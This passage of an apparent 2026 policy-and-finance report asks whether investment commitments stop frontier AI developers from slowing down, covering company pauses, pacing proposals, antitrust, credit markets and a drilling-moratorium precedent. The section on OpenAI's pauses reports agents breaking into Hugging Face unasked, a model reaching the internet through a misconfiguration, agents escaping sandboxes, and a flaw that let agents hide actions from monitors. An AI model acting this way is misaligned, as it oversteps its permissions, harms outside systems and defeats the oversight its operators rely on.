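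Offering opponents of a slowdown an agreement that reliably bound China too could show whether they object because of China or because of lost profits. Those worried only about China should accept it, but a worldwide limit would still reduce orders for chips and delay new models, so those worried about profits would not.

### Did the money change what governments did?

The industry's spending has achieved little so far. The RAISE Act survived, and Congress didn't override state laws. Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote some of the most sweeping state AI laws in Colorado and California, won seats in the House with Public First's help.

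Some of the politicians Leading the Future supported didn't adopt its views either. Donalds endorsed state AI regulation after the group had spent over $2 million on his campaign for governor. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received $1.1 million in support, called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000, was closer to the group's position and stressed the need to preserve American innovation. He may have held that view before the group supported him, since groups usually give to politicians who agree with them.

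Public opinion probably limited the influence of the industry's spending. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who now works for a progressive advocacy group, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would fear being "on the wrong side of voters" more than industry spending. His group favours more regulation, but his prediction is plausible after an election in which voters in 43 cities also chose to restrict data centres.

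The industry may still get what it wants from Congress, because blocking a law is much easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop a limit on AI, and the president can veto one that passes. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made the same point about the 60 votes after the election. Access to a few senators could therefore help the industry more than many wins in safe House seats. But Congress was passing very little in 2026, so its failure to regulate AI is weak evidence that lobbying worked. The 60-vote rule also protects state laws, since 41 senators can block a federal bill overriding them.

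## Have heavily invested companies and governments slowed anything anyway?

Yes, they did so several times in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted some training and held back a model, and American states and cities blocked some data centres. But most of the companies' delays lasted only weeks, and each company decided for itself when to start and end them.

The table lists the main cases. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for completing tasks.

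| Who | What stopped | What continued | How long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of its Mythos model | Sales of other models | February to June | Too dangerous for the public |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning aimed at deploying its latest models | Preparations to release GPT-6 Astra | Two weeks in August, and until 28 August for its largest planned run | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
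| Anthropic | Some cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Other training | Several weeks in the summer | Models had entered outside computer systems during tests |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Service to customers, apparently | 20 September to 1 October | A model had reached the internet |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on later models | From 28 September, with no announced end | Unauthorised behaviour |
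| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Other research, sales and product releases | At least six weeks, from November to January | Stronger security and alignment |
| New York | New data centres of 50 megawatts or more | Existing data centres | Up to a year from 14 July | Power, land and cost |

### OpenAI's pauses

In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and nobody had asked them to attack the company. OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week after that run restarted,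 so the pause can't have delayed its flagship model by much.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* counts this as the company's second pause in three months. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and announced this on 23 October.

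During the eleven-day pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had used and tightened its network restrictions. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use.

Outsiders can't tell whether the pause was long enough to fix all the weaknesses. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found others, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

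OpenAI and its investors bore the cost of the pause. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the amount, but the hypothetical developer described earlier, which spends $28 billion a year on computing for training and research, would waste about $840 million by pausing that work for 11 days. Suppliers probably lost very little, since few computing contracts would let a customer stop paying for such a short pause.

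OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. By then it had presumably spent most of the money needed to develop the model, so it had little left to spend and a whole product's revenue to gain by going ahead. The halt is therefore better evidence than a training pause that companies sometimes hold back despite a financial incentive to continue, unless OpenAI expected the model's misbehaviour to cost more than its sales would bring in.

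The decision didn't stop OpenAI from developing later models. In November it published a chart that includes GPT-6.2 and a stronger internal model, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Altman's decision not to list OpenAI's shares in 2026 didn't slow any training either. It could make future pauses easier, because OpenAI won't yet have public shareholders demanding growth. But it could make them harder, because OpenAI must raise the money for its computing contracts from private investors, who may be nervous about a pause too.

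### Anthropic weakened its pledge, then delayed a model anyway

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company will manage the risks of its models, used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

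This exception concerns competition with rivals rather than Anthropic's debts. Anthropic must pay for its computing whether it is ahead or behind, so if it had been worried mainly about that bill, it would have wanted the exception to apply when it was ahead too.

Anthropic was already holding back Mythos at the time. Amodei later wrote that keeping it from the public until June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post otherwise sceptical of Anthropic's caution.

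*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time to make them safer.

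But the essay did not stop any development, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The only step Anthropic took alone was to promise outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Limits on the speed of progress would require an agreement between companies in democratic countries and, later, one with China.

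Anthropic has only partly kept its promise on evaluators. Tech Trenches reports that METR's researchers worked inside the company from August to October, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have both withheld full access from evaluators because they want to protect their intellectual property.

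Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October prospectus as saying that the company would admit evaluators on its own, but that the rest of its pacing plan had to cover the whole industry. Yet Anthropic also disclosed there that it had chosen alone to put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month, to improve its defences against theft of intellectual property and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

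Tech Trenches argues that this is the same delay Amodei announced on 30 November. That is probably right, since both descriptions involve pretraining the next frontier model and protecting its weights. If so, Anthropic chose the delay before the November sell-off and kept to it afterwards. Investors could have known about most of it when they bought $81 billion of shares in the 19 November listing, and when the price jumped on 30 November.

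Under the plan in the new essay, Anthropic would start pretraining in January instead of November, or later if its safety work wasn't going well enough, the Associated Press reports. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision.

He also announced a 14-day wait after Anthropic trains any model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, but can use it for safety and security work. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety projects, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

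The 14-day wait delays Anthropic's research very little if new models are only slightly better at research than old ones. Suppose a new model would let researchers work 20% faster. In 14 days without it, they do work that would have taken 11.7 days with it, so Anthropic loses a little over two days. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. In a 90-day wait, a developer would lose 15 days if the new model made research 20% faster, and 45 days if it doubled the speed.

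Moving the staff may slow Anthropic down more than the 14-day wait does, because researchers aren't improving the next model while they work on security. But Amodei didn't say how long they would work on it.

Even with the delay, Anthropic is probably moving faster than it was last year. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If progress stopped completely for six weeks, Anthropic would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as at the old rate (2 × 46/52). METR's estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end the six weeks would cancel about half of the increase.

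### Proposals for limits that would bind everyone

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, joined Altman and Musk in supporting Amodei's September call, but the governments that would have to enforce a slowdown did not. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Beijing rejected it as firmly as Trump had, calling it a "Cold War playbook".

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that companies could use to set common limits. He asked developers to agree on a level of capability that none would go beyond until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which is

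log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

where N is the number of tokens in the test text and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. At around 0.76, OpenAI's models began consistently solving mathematical problems that had long been open, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from 37% to 47% between 0.99 and 0.76.

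Under Pachocki's plan, companies might agree, for example, not to train a model that scored below 0.70 until they had reached a certain milestone. The one milestone he gave as an example was a successor to today's tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning. But he set no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also didn't say who would check whether companies had reached the milestone, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

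Perplexity scores from different companies are hard to compare because each company divides text into tokens differently and trains on different data. Perplexity also measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, despite being far more capable and released almost three years later. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years, so the "other measurements" that Pachocki wants to include would matter a great deal.

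OpenAI gave up some secrecy with the proposal, since its rivals can now see how its pretraining is progressing, but the proposal didn't oblige it to stop anything. On 30 November the company also said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked its rivals to commit to the same, again without a numerical threshold or a way to enforce one.

Amodei's November essay goes further and asks for legislation that would let a regulator block the release of a dangerous model and stop a company from training it or using it internally. This is much stronger than the draft bill Anthropic was showing Congress in October. Tech Trenches says the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A company can safely ask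 for a law that Congress is unlikely to pass, so the essay is weak evidence of how Anthropic would react to a real order to stop.

### States and cities have limited construction

Governments have been more willing to limit data centres than AI models. New York's order of 14 July applies to new sites of 50 megawatts or more. Amodei estimates that a gigawatt of computing costs $10–15 billion a year, so 50 megawatts would cost $500–750 million a year. The order therefore exempts ordinary data centres but covers any on the scale that frontier developers want. OpenAI's planned Nvidia systems alone would need 200 times the threshold of 50 megawatts.

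Texas has also paused approvals. In November, voters across the country decided 41 ballot measures on data centres, by one count. By another count, voters in 43 cities chose restrictions, so the two must define a measure differently. A federal moratorium is still only a proposal.

These limits mostly address concerns about power, land and cost rather than the dangers of AI. They hurt site developers, builders, landowners and towns that had hoped for the tax revenue, but they don't affect training on existing chips. A data centre takes a year or two to build, so New York's order could hardly reduce anyone's computing power before the second half of 2027, and a company can try to build in another state in the meantime.

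If enough states did the same, though, the effect could be much larger than that of any pause a company has chosen. The UBS estimate that construction pauses could threaten around 30% of the American capacity due in 2028 implies a lasting, industry-wide shortage of computing. Developers would then have to decide whether to cut back on training or on serving customers. Local limits could therefore slow frontier development even if nobody intended it, or they could just make AI more expensive to use.

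The federal government has the most to lose from a fall in AI investment, and it has refused to slow AI down, while states and cities have acted. This fits the theory that financial exposure deters governments from setting limits, but the difference could also have other causes. The federal government is responsible for competing with China, and people in a town with a new data centre see its effects on their electricity bills. New York doesn't fit the theory well, because it has acted even though its budget relies heavily on taxes from Wall Street.

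### Were the companies' delays too cheap to matter?

Tech Trenches makes a good case that they were. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will be able to check when it starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The delay affected a model that wouldn't have earned anything for months, and Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before the listing.

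The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The cost of wasted computing also supports the sceptics, because it will be much lower than the $5.7 billion estimated earlier for a six-week pause. That estimate assumed that all training and research stopped, but Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of one model and can use many of those chips for other research.

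Amodei replies that six weeks is "substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. American companies are usually 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the same delay would use up 12% to 23% of that lead. A developer that falls behind can lose customers quickly, as Anthropic's usage-based sales show.

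Both sides could be right, since a company can lose little computing to a delay and still lose a lot of competitive ground. It is too early to know how much ground Anthropic has lost. Its rivals have also had delays, which will have reduced the damage.

If the sceptics are right that short delays are cheap, the argument that invested capital prevents them is also weaker. A company that can afford to stop pretraining for six weeks could probably afford to do so every year. Fear of falling behind would then explain better than computing contracts why companies don't pause more often, and Anthropic's February policy change supports this explanation.

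The capital invested in AI companies does not make it impossible for them to slow down. Anthropic delayed a model even though it had hundreds of billions of dollars of commitments and was only weeks from a share sale. But the delays were far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk. No company in 2026 stopped frontier training for that long, and no government ordered one to. Fixed contracts would start to threaten a developer's survival in a halt of that length.

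The companies' leaders say they don't want a long halt, so the absence of one doesn't show that money prevented it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed the last of these.

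None of these reasons is financial, though the prospectus gave investors financial reasons to worry about pauses. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Such a pause would bind Amodei's rivals too, so his answer would help separate his fear of them from his other objections.

Anthropic could face a harder test in January. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if the company's safety work isn't ready, and by then a rival may have released a better model. If both happen, Anthropic would have to choose between keeping that promise and catching up, with tens of billions of dollars of computing to pay for in the coming year.

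## Can financial pressure also favour slowing down?

AI developers might earn more if they all slowed down together, because much of what each company spends on its next model only keeps it level with rivals that are spending just as much.

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. The table gives their profits in billions of dollars a year, with A's first. The numbers are invented.

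| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 10, 10 | 1, 13 |
| A races | 13, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B slows, A earns 13 by racing and 10 by slowing. If B races, A earns 4 by racing and 1 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and earn 4 each, although they would earn 10 each if both slowed.

The leading labs seem to recognise this problem. In July they signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

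Real companies make this choice repeatedly, which could let them cooperate without a contract. Suppose each developer slows for as long as the other does, but races forever once the other has raced. Let δ be what a dollar of next year's profit is worth to a company today. A company that keeps slowing earns 10 every year. One that cheats earns 13 in the first year and 4 in every later year. Slowing pays at least as well when

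10/(1 − δ) ≥ 13 + 4δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. A healthy company values next year's profit at far more than a third of this year's, so the arrangement should hold. If cheating goes unnoticed for two years, however, δ must be at least 0.58. And if a one-year lead is enough to win the market permanently, the threat of future racing won't deter anyone.

### Suppliers and lenders would lose from the same agreement

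The first table leaves out the developers' suppliers and those suppliers' lenders. The next table adds them, again with invented profits in billions of dollars.

| | Both race | Both slow |
|---|---|---|
| The two developers together | 8 | 20 |
| Chipmaker | 10 | 4 |
| Data-centre owners and their lenders | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 22 | 26 |

The developers gain $12 billion from slowing down, and the others lose $8 billion. A fund that owns a share of every company gains overall, but an investor who owns only the chipmaker sees its profit fall by 60%. With slightly different numbers, the total could fall instead of rising.

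Investors therefore do not all benefit from the same pace of AI development. In Kommersant's *Долги растут не по уму* (2026), Elena Nefedova of the investment firm Astero Falcon says that if companies build capacity more slowly, suppliers will earn less and some borrowers will find it harder to repay their debts. When AI shares fell on 14 September, Insider Monkey's *Michael Burry Is Pushing Back on AI-Slowdown Calls* singled out two neoclouds, CoreWeave and Nebius, as unusually direct tests of this risk.

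### Would an agreement break competition law?

Some of the developers' extra $12 billion would come from avoiding duplicate spending. But some might come from their customers, who would wait longer for better models and see fewer price cuts, a harm that competition law is meant to prevent.

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, opponents could describe a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers some joint research, would protect the companies only partly.

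A safety motive may be a weak defence. In 1978 a society of American engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow down and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers accept that AI should slow down for safety, but object to the companies arranging it privately. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Those statements show that the companies' leaders liked the idea of a slower pace, but not that they agreed with each other to slow down.

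Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one to begin giving people confidence in its safety. His colleague Chris Lehane also said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could work together on safety without a waiver, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. They may all be right, since sharing safety test results carries much less legal risk than agreeing on when to train the next model.

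The law therefore hinders private agreements between companies to slow down, which might cost developers less than any other kind of slowdown. Companies that make such an agreement risk a lawsuit, though a company can still pause alone and a government can order everyone to slow down.

### Is safety a cover for protecting the leaders?

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's plan would help Anthropic because new companies couldn't afford to comply with the rules. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, a sum most start-ups couldn't afford.

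A pause could help the leading labs in other ways. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation, suggests it would give them time to recover the cost of their existing models. It could also give them a convenient explanation if progress was levelling off anyway.

This charge fits some of the companies' behaviour better than the rest. Anthropic delayed its next model unilaterally, which gave rivals a chance to catch up and so is a poor way to suppress competition. Amodei had also been warning about AI risks long before Anthropic had investors. But a company can sincerely believe AI is dangerous and still prefer the remedy that hurts its competitors most.

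If the critics are right, there is a financial motive for slowing down, but it is limited. A company that wanted to protect its lead would favour rules that are expensive for newcomers, but it would have much less reason to accept a cap on its own largest training runs.

### Investors who want companies to build less

Cathie Wood of ARK Invest argues that shortages of electricity and chips could force companies to spend more carefully. According to IBTimes UK, she said this could make the AI boom "longer-lasting and much healthier" and contrasted it with the overinvestment before the dot-com crash. Her funds invest in fast-growing technology companies, so she has an interest in persuading clients that a sell-off is good news.

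Invesco expects slower construction to make the hyperscalers more disciplined and ease pressure on interest rates. It also thinks restrictions could strengthen the hyperscalers' position, because these companies already control enormous amounts of computing and newer companies would struggle to build their own. Invesco earns fees on the money clients keep invested, which gives it a similar reason to reassure them.

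Michael Burry, known for predicting the American housing crash, thinks companies are spending far too much on data centres and expects large write-offs around 2028 or 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Sounds Fresh Alarm On Big Tech's AI Spending*. He points out that the hyperscalers' free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, is turning negative while their borrowing accelerates. He also objects to Google investing in AI companies that then buy computing from it.

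But Burry doesn't support the call to slow frontier AI. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S.* reports that he called it "self-serving" because it would protect the leading companies from Chinese and open-source competitors. In a post on 13 September he said that large language models aren't AI, so there is nothing to slow down. He added that companies about to sell shares need hype, and that a voluntary slowdown could disguise a real fall in growth, according to Vanguardia's *Crisis de gigantes en IA es 'pura exageración y palabrería'* (2026).

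Burry would profit if AI shares fell. Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Says Big Tech CEOs Are Betting On 'Too Big To Fail'* lists his bets against Nvidia, Oracle, Nebius and several others. His financial interest is a reason to check his figures, but it doesn't make them wrong.

All three investors are talking mainly about construction. A hyperscaler could follow their advice by building fewer data centres while its customers kept training larger models in existing ones.

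Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), a Hungarian market update from December, argues that slower training could please shareholders. Most of Anthropic's computing spending goes on work other than serving paying customers, so a slower pace might let it concentrate on earning money from the models it has. Slowing down would save money over several years if Anthropic signed fewer new contracts, but a short pause would save little because Anthropic must pay for most of its computing anyway.

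### What fund managers told Bank of America

Bank of America surveyed fund managers between 6 and 12 November, just after the post-election sell-off. Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה* reports that 193 managers took part and 169 of them answered the global questions. Only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020. Kommersant adds that 42% preferred companies to strengthen their balance sheets and 33% wanted them to pay more to shareholders.

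A record net 38% of managers said companies were investing too much, after subtracting those who said companies were investing too little. The share expecting at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months rose to 52%, from 30% in October. Bank of America's analysts described the "big message" as a call for a pause or slowdown in AI capital spending, according to CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (2026).

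The managers were worried about debt as well as share prices. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that when the bank asked where a credit crisis was most likely to begin, 38% chose hyperscalers' bonds and 30% chose private credit.

This is good evidence that many professional investors don't want the fastest possible build-out. It is much weaker evidence that they would support limits on frontier AI, because the reported answers are about spending rather than training or safety. An investor might want Microsoft to spend less and still want Anthropic to release a better model next month.

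More of the managers still held an above-average share of technology stocks than a below-average one, although the gap had shrunk from 37 percentage points to 12 in a month. Other firms disagreed with their caution, including Morgan Stanley, which said the AI spending boom would make 2027 "the year to embrace risk", according to Asianet Newsable's *BofA Says AI 'Euphoria' Is Over After Fund Managers Cut Tech Exposure*.

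### How credit markets can slow construction without a law

When lenders become nervous about a company, they sell its bonds and the price falls. The company still owes the same interest on those bonds, but new lenders will want at least the return they could get by buying the old bonds at the lower price.

CoreWeave sold bonds in 2026 that pay 9.75% a year and mature in October 2031. By November they were trading at about 80 cents on the dollar, according to ABC Money's *CoreWeave bond purchase* (2026). A buyer who paid $80 would receive $9.75 a year and then $100 at maturity, a return of almost 16% a year if CoreWeave paid in full. Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026) reports that another CoreWeave bond, maturing in 2032, had already fallen to 75 cents in mid-October.

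An increase of that size can stop a project without any regulator forbidding it. Suppose a company borrows $8 billion to build a data centre that earns $1.2 billion a year after running costs. At 9.75%, the company pays $780 million a year in interest and makes money. At 16%, it pays $1.28 billion and loses money even before repaying any of the loan.

CoreWeave is particularly vulnerable because its operations can't fund its growth. In the first nine months of 2026 it spent $23.6 billion on capital projects, but its operations brought in only $5.6 billion of cash. Its net interest costs in the third quarter were $846 million, about four times its operating income. Protos reports that the price of insuring its debt implied a nearly 60% chance of default within five years. Traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance of bankruptcy by 2029 at 28%. The difference may be partly because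 insurance prices include a reward for bearing risk and a company can default without going bankrupt.

CoreWeave co-founder Brian Venturo bought $30 million of the company's bonds and said he would hold them until they matured. This suggests he expects the company to survive, though he has sold over $1.2 billion of its shares.

Other borrowers had trouble too. According to IBTimes UK's *The Global Economy Is Betting Heavily on AI* (2026), companies issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June but only $23 billion in September. About $18 billion of bank loans for an Oracle data-centre campus came under stress, JPMorgan tightened its lending, and the neocloud Firmus shelved a share sale in which it had sought a valuation above $30 billion.

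But the market reopened. Goldman Sachs counted five AI-related bond sales worth $67 billion between 29 October and early November, nearly three times September's total, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%* (2026). One hyperscaler can borrow tens of billions of dollars in a single sale, so a quiet month isn't strong evidence of a lasting squeeze. Világgazdaság reports that AI-related borrowing for the year had passed $500 billion by December. The hyperscalers accounted for $279 billion, more than two and a half times what they borrowed in all of 2025.

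Lenders were mainly avoiding weaker borrowers. In early November, insuring Nvidia's debt cost about 1.4% of the insured amount a year, compared with about 11% for CoreWeave. But the cost had risen in a month by 76% for Nvidia and 44% for Amazon, which complicates Wood's claim that lenders welcomed slower building. The increases and Wood's claim could both be true if costs rose sharply in October and then fell slightly after the election.

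### Did anyone cut their spending plans?

CoreWeave has raised its forecast for annual capital spending to $35–39 billion, IBTimes UK reports. If that forecast is for 2026, CoreWeave had $11–15 billion left to spend in the last three months of the year.

CoreWeave also told investors that it wouldn't sell more unsecured bonds at current yields and would rely instead on customer prepayments, operating cash and loans that it can draw on over time. It expected about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits within three months, which would cover more than half of the remaining spending. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that the chipmaker had agreed to buy, through April 2032, any capacity CoreWeave couldn't sell. In effect, the companies that want more AI computing have partly replaced the lenders who were losing confidence in it.

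The hyperscalers had also raised their 2026 spending plans by October, and Microsoft's $5 billion cut was due to late deliveries rather than expensive credit. Those plans predate the November sell-off. The companies usually update them with their quarterly results, so a change might not become public until early 2027.

### Would a credit squeeze make AI safer?

Prolonged financial pressure could delay construction of new computing capacity, and developers who run short might then train fewer large models. But they might instead keep training and serve fewer customers, so less construction doesn't guarantee slower progress at the frontier.

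Bankruptcies could even make computing cheaper. If a neocloud spends $10 billion on a data centre and goes bankrupt, a rival might buy it for $5 billion. The new owner needs only half as much income to earn the same percentage return, so it can charge less. Gartner expects more than 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030. If hyperscalers bought them, fewer companies would control the chips. This could make an agreement on the pace of AI development easier to reach, but those companies would have more power to resist a government that wanted to impose one.

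A developer in financial trouble might take more risks with safety. Suppose releasing a model now, without another three months of testing, carries a 5% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion. A developer worth $1 trillion could have to pay all of it, so it has good reason to wait. A struggling developer worth $2 billion can lose at most $2 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million. If it also needs the new model's revenue to avoid bankruptcy, it has a strong incentive to release early.

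A struggling developer would also be an unreliable partner in an agreement to slow down. If the developer has only a 30% chance of surviving until next year, a dollar of next year's profit is worth at most 30 cents to it now. That is below the one-third threshold in the two-company example, so it would do better to cheat than to keep the agreement.

These arguments are plausible but mostly conjecture. EconoTimes cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid as it tried to catch up with Airbus. The case shows that commercial pressure can damage safety, but the pressure came from a competitor rather than lenders, so the case is better evidence about racing than about debt.

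The AI industry's record in 2026 is more encouraging. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in a year when it may use up $45 billion of cash, about 80% more than it had forecast. Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety work instead of cutting its safety teams. But investors were still willing to fund OpenAI, and Anthropic had just raised $81 billion. Neither company had to choose between safety and survival, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a developer would do if it were running out of money.

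From a safety standpoint, a credit squeeze also hurts the wrong companies. It is hardest on indebted companies that rent out computing capacity, such as CoreWeave, while the hyperscalers and the best-funded developers can keep working on the most capable models. Lenders return when they expect to be repaid, whether or not anyone has used the delay to make AI safer. Bank of America expects AI-related borrowing to rise by 31% in 2027, to $685 billion, before falling in 2028.

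## How were other capital-heavy industries restrained, and what would make slowing AI cheaper?

Lenders slow an industry to protect their money, but governments have sometimes stopped part of an industry to protect the public, even after its owners had spent billions of dollars. The US government suspended deepwater oil drilling in 2010, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, and Germany closed its last nuclear power plants between 2011 and 2023. The owners failed to prevent the measures in all three cases, so these examples can't show how often owners succeed, but they do show what the measures cost and who paid.

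### The deepwater drilling moratorium

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and began the largest oil spill in US history. In late May the Interior Department suspended most new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months. The order halted 33 rigs in the Gulf, according to IADC's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, an archived page of the commission that investigated the spill. The order didn't apply to the 591 deepwater wells already producing oil, or to more than 4,500 wells in shallow water.

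Companies that supply offshore rigs sued over the moratorium on 7 June, and a judge blocked it two weeks later. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, backed the companies, and the appeals court refused to reinstate the moratorium (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit*, 2010). Four days later the Interior Secretary issued a new order that banned drilling based on the equipment used instead of the depth of the water. He lifted it on 12 October, seven weeks early.

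Opponents also used economic forecasts to argue against the moratorium. The Institute for Energy Research's *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium* (2010) estimated national losses of $2.8 billion in output and 12,046 jobs. An article circulated by the House Natural Resources Committee (2010) shows that a campaign called Save US Energy Jobs sponsored the study. Other forecasts were far higher, including one of nearly a million lost jobs.

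In September, a group of federal agencies published its own estimate through the Commerce Department. *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010) put the loss at 8,000 to 12,000 temporary jobs and estimated that drilling companies would spend $2.9 billion in the Gulf over six months instead of $4.8 billion. Spending didn't fall further partly because the companies still owed rent on idle rigs, much as an AI developer would still owe rent on idle chips.

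Of the 46 rigs in the Gulf before the explosion, 41 were still there in September. Rig owners kept most of their crews, using some for maintenance, because skilled workers would be expensive to replace. They told officials they could not keep the crews on through a longer moratorium. A short halt with a known end date was therefore cheaper per month than a long one would have been.

The official job estimate is partly a guess. Knowledge Problem's *Estimating job losses due to the deepwater drilling moratorium* says that officials first calculated a loss of nearly 20,000 jobs, then counted only 40% to 60% of them. They argued that the halt was temporary and that clean-up spending would offset the losses, but admitted they didn't know the right adjustment.

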